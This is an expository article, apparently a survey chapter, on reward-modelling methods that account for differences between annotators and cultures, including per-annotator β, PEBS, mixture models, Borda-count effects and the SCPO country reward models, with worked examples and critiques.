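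AI judges may be more useful for finding cultural disagreements than for settling them. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, examined eight sets of human safety ratings and estimated that about 10% of the items would probably pass as safe if no annotators came from the cultures that object to them. Language models could not reliably predict how people from a given culture would rate an item, but after fine-tuning they could help identify the items on which cultures disagreed, so that a developer could send those to people.

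## Methods that let annotators and groups differ

Sending contested answers to people from several cultures helps only if the training method can represent their disagreement. The standard Bradley–Terry model can't, because it gives every annotator the same β and reward function. Researchers have relaxed both assumptions, though several of their methods can treat a group's real disagreement as carelessness.

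### A β for each annotator, trait or answer

The simplest change gives annotator j a personal rationality parameter:

P_j(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β_j · (r(A) − r(B)))].

The reward r is still the same for everyone, so annotators differ only in β, which measures how closely they follow r. Their choices show only how one annotator's β compares with another's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that measuring the actual value of β requires a calibration task with a known reward.

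One β per person is still crude, since someone may judge recipes carefully and tax advice carelessly. Liu, Shi and Sun describe newer methods that let β vary with the type of question or with the annotator's background. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, took the second approach with PRISM's raters. They coded 11 traits, including age, religion and location, as 38 numbers and set

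β(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ₃₈x₃₈.

Setting the weight of x₁ to 1 fixes the scale. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward while holding the weights γ constant and improving the weights while holding the reward constant. On 42,306 comparisons, being in the United States raised β by 0.158 relative to a baseline group, and being somewhat familiar with language models raised it by 0.203. Fluent English raised it by only 0.009.

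Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a higher β as greater rationality or expertise. But PRISM's many British and American participants probably pull the shared reward towards their own tastes, so anyone with those tastes will seem more rational.

Suppose two groups are equally careful, with a β of 1, and every comparison has a reward gap of 2. The larger group determines the shared reward. The smaller group agrees with it on three quarters of the questions and holds the opposite view on the rest. Its members pick the answer with the higher shared reward 69% of the time, compared with 88% in the larger group. The model fits these choices by assigning the smaller group a β of 0.4, as if its members were careless on every question, and their choices have less influence on the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun also describe methods that use β to decide whom to ask, so a developer might consult this group less often.

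Giving each group its own β would not fix the earlier example of pooling two groups that want opposite things. Unless each group also had its own reward, the lead of the more consistent group's answer would grow from 0.175 to about 0.22.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

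β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))]

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. The researchers tested this on puzzles designed to trigger known biases, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. Models trained with the adjusted β chose biased answers less often than models trained without it.

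Unlike those puzzles, many everyday choices have no correct or even clearly better answer, so the result depends on what the judging model classifies as a bias. If it classified Ana's dislike of gambling as a bias, her choices would have almost no effect on the reward.

### Different uses of the same scale

Some datasets, including PRISM, contain ratings, and people use rating scales differently. Some tend to pick the ends of the scale, which survey researchers call extreme responding, and some tend to agree with any statement, which is called acquiescence. Both tendencies can make countries look different when their opinions are the same. If 10% of people in one country agree with everything and the rest are evenly split, 55% will agree with a statement and 55% with its opposite. Cross-national surveys have often found more extreme answers in Latin America and more answers near the middle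 in East Asia.

Annotators on a single team can differ widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made aesthetic judgements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the proportion of 1s and 5s among their scores ranged from 10% to 81%.

Suppose Ines rates three answers 90, 50 and 10 out of 100, and Tom rates the same answers 75, 65 and 55. They agree on the order and the relative spacing. A system that counts ten points as one unit of reward would still infer a gap of 8 units between the best and worst answers from Ines's ratings, and a gap of 2 units from Tom's.

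When annotators disagree, differences in how much of the rating scale they use can change which answer wins. Ines mildly prefers answer D to answer E and gives them 60 and 35. Tom strongly prefers E and gives it 75 and D 55, a gap as wide as his usual range. The averages are 57.5 for D and 55 for E, so D wins. If the system first divided each person's gap by the width of their usual range, E would win easily.

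That correction assumes that Tom feels as strongly as Ines but uses less of the scale. He might instead care less, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which is true. Turning the ratings into comparisons avoids the scale, since Tom and Ines order the first three answers identically, but it also discards any information about how strongly they feel.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a correction for each rater. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it works as follows:

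1. Train one reward model on everybody's comparisons.
2. For each rater j, fit a straight line from the model's scores to that person's ratings, so that rating = a_j · r + b_j + error. The slope a_j says how far the person spreads their ratings, and the offset b_j says how generous they are.
3. Move each person's slope towards the population's average slope, using

a_j(final) = w_j · a_j + (1 − w_j) · a_average, with w_j = s² / (s² + V_j).

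4. Do the same for the offset.

Here s² is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and V_j is the uncertainty in this rater's slope, which shrinks as they rate more answers. If the two are equal, the rater's own slope gets half the weight. With four times as many ratings, it gets 80%.

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings held out from the fitting. With one line for everybody, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100. Giving each rater their own line reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the single line. On a separate set of ratings of harmful content, the reduction was 9.7%. PEBS beats the single line once a rater has scored about five answers, but does worse with about three. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj warns that PEBS pulls people with few ratings furthest towards the average, which could particularly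 affect under-represented groups.

PEBS does not change the system's prediction of which of two answers a person prefers. It adjusts scores along a rising straight line, which keeps them in the same order, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. Most of the improvement came from the line's offset, which has no effect when one person compares two answers. PEBS is therefore more useful for predicting or combining ratings than for choosing an answer for one person.

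Raj also checked whether six traits, including region, age and education, predicted how raters used the scale. Only gender did, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. So correcting for each country would have achieved little in PRISM, although surveys of people who don't speak English or work online might give a different result.

Raj reports that most of the variation in slopes comes from differences in values rather than rating style. An annotator who dislikes what the shared model rewards will have a shallow slope, whatever their rating habits, because the model's scores predict their ratings poorly. PEBS then moves that slope towards the average, which makes the annotator's unusual values look more typical.

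### Hidden types of annotator

A mixture model lets people want different things. It assumes that annotators belong to a few types, each with its own reward function r_k. If a share π_k of annotators belongs to type k, then

P(A over B) = Σ π_k / [1 + exp(−(r_k(A) − r_k(B)))].

The data don't label each annotator's type. A common way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation, which starts with rough guesses at the reward functions and calculates how probable each annotator's choices would be under each one. It then refits each reward function, giving more weight to the annotators who probably belong to that type, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions that train a separate language model for each type. MixDPO, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026)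 mentions, instead learns how sensitivity to differences between answers varies across the population.

This works only if the data contain enough information to separate the types. The proof that Raheja and Pochhi report, that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal hidden types, is easiest to see with three answers and two imaginary populations:

| Ranking | Population 1: no preferences | Population 2: two opposed groups |
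|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If each person makes a single comparison, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so no number of these comparisons would distinguish the populations. Full rankings would distinguish them quickly, because nobody in the second population ranks B first or last.

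Knowing who made each choice also helps. Someone in the second population who picks A over B will also pick B over C, whereas someone in the first who does so is equally likely to pick B or C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without this information, no estimator in a broad standard class can reliably recover how much reward gaps vary between people. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) separated two annotators with strong but opposite preferences in a toy example without data on who made each choice, but the same approach failed on a larger problem.

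*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split between answers A and B has at least three possible explanations. Everyone might be choosing at random, half might always prefer A and half B, or nobody might have a preference and the form might have forced them to pick. A developer should average away the noise in the first case, personalise the answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third. Anonymous votes can't show which case applies.

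One method is to ask some annotators the same question twice and to let people decline to choose. The share who decline shows how many have no preference. Repeating questions helps separate noise from lasting differences between people, because only noise makes a person contradict their own earlier answer, while either can make two people disagree. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. If each had also contradicted their own earlier answer 15% of the time, the remaining 12 points would come from lasting differences.

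This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their stable preferences. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, they will seem more consistent than they are, and the calculation will exaggerate the lasting differences. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. The repeated ratings in Savani and colleagues' study were a similar check with real people.

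### What a single reward model learns from a divided population

Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that fitting one reward function to annotators who want different things gives a result close to a Borda count. In this voting system, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it.

An answer's average win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the answers it could face. If the data cover every pair equally, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in order of this rate, which is also the order a Borda count would give. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a more exact version:

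observed win rate of x = λ · r(x) + win rate of x that the model predicts.

The λ term comes from a small penalty that developers add to keep rewards from growing without limit. As λ approaches zero, the model's predicted average win rates match the observed ones.

A Borda count can overlook a minority with strong preferences because each win counts the same however much the voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of students asking about college, where a low-income minority cares a great deal about Pell Grants, US government grants for students who need financial help. Suppose these students are 20% of users and give an answer that mentions the grants a reward 10 points higher than the alternative. The other 80% find that answer slightly long and give it a reward 1 point lower. Its average reward is then 1.2 points higher than the alternative's, but it wins only about 42%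 of comparisons, so the fitted model scores it 0.34 points lower.

A better algorithm couldn't fix this using the same data. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons, any method that doesn't know who made each choice can produce a result arbitrarily far from the average of the annotators' rewards. The average may not be the right target either, because it requires a common unit for different people's preferences, which their choices don't provide. It also gives more influence to people who state stronger feelings, whereas a Borda count limits how much one person can affect the result.

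It also depends on which answers are included. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so B comes first with an average of 70%. If C is removed, A wins, even though nobody ranked C first.

Procaccia and colleagues are especially concerned about near-copies, because adding several versions of C would increase B's lead without adding information about what people want. Language models often produce such copies. For example, a batch of similar secular answers could change how a reward model ranks two religious ones, even if no annotator changed their mind. The researchers' remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset. In a small test with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the rewards from this method much less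 than those from the standard method.

### Reward models for seven countries

A developer who knows where annotators live does not need to discover types. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Its method, SCPO, uses an existing "global" reward model to select which of a country's comparisons to learn from.

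1. The global model scores both answers in each comparison that the country's PRISM raters made.
2. A filter discards comparisons where the global model already agrees with the rater. It keeps a comparison only if the global model gives the rater's choice a probability below a threshold, such as 50%.
3. Each remaining comparison gets the weight

W = min(exp((r_global(chosen) − r_global(rejected)) / T), 1)

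where T controls how quickly the weight falls.

4. The global model then trains further on these comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty multiplied by W.

With T at 1, a comparison has a weight of 0.61 if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.5 higher than the chosen one, and a weight of 0.05 if the gap is 3. Oh and colleagues reason that a slight disagreement is likely to be a genuine cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme view.

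They tested the models on raters whose comparisons they had kept out of training. These are the average accuracies across the seven countries, starting from a reward model by OpenAssistant:

| Method | All of a country's comparisons | Only those where the country's raters and the global model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Ordinary training on the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
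| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The tuned version beat ordinary training by 1.3 points on average while using just over half the data. Choosing comparisons at random instead of by the global model's scores gave 60.3%, so the choice of data matters. In Mexico, the untuned version gained almost 7 points. With Tülu 3, a larger starting model, the best version of SCPO beat ordinary training by only 0.15 points, and adding the filter made it worse than ordinary training.

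Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with national opinion surveys. SCPO's average match was 89.7%, compared with 83.0% for the global model and 83.3% for an earlier method that predicts a group's preferences. But this test covered only four countries, which the researchers chose partly because SCPO had done best there on the PRISM comparisons.

The right-hand column of the table shows a larger problem. Where a country's raters differ from the global model, the tuned model matches the raters' choices less than 30% of the time, hardly more often than after ordinary training. Oh and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because they regard a very high score on these comparisons as a sign of a skewed model. Some of the raters' choices in these cases must indeed be mistakes, which a model shouldn't copy.

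Still, the weights are based on the same assumption as a low β, that people who strongly contradict the shared reward are probably unreliable. Suppose most Chilean raters preferred a religious reply to grief and the global model scored a secular one much higher. SCPO would give those comparisons almost no weight, however consistently Chileans made the same choice. Agreement among a country's raters would be better evidence of a real difference than the size of their disagreement with a model trained on other people's preferences.

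Oh and colleagues warn against assuming that models trained on PRISM's English conversations would suit Spanish speakers in Chile or Hebrew speakers in Israel. They also acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities, so the stereotyping objection to the kitchen game's agents applies here too.

### When several answers are acceptable

Even a model fitted to one country may have to choose between answers that people there find equally acceptable. Malaysia's independence could date from 1957, when the Federation of Malaya left British rule, or from 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined it to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that rewarding only one answer can discard other good ones.

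In one study, language models wrote prompts on topics taken from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, with three answers to each prompt. Twenty Malaysians from Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous backgrounds judged the answers, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than choosing a favourite. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. A method that kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded the other acceptable ones.

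One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three judges accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Accepting both does not imply that a judge was confused or careless. Asking only for the best answer would have hidden the overlap in what the judges accepted.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural pluralism than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, since they show that at least some discarded answers appealed to people for coherent local or practical reasons, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

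Chua and colleagues describe the study as a diagnosis, not an estimate of what Malaysians in general prefer. With only three judges per prompt, the study can't show much about how opinion divides. They also assigned judges at random, so people from outside Sabah or Sarawak may have judged questions that mainly concern those states. They think the random assignment makes 79% an underestimate, though it could also have led judges to accept answers that local people would reject.

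They did not train a reward model either. A reward model can give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores, so it doesn't have to discard the second-best one. That answer is more likely to be lost later, when a language model is trained to produce the highest-scoring answer, or when a developer keeps only the winner of each comparison as an example to imitate. If annotators were asked whether each answer is acceptable, the developer would at least know when more than one is worth keeping.
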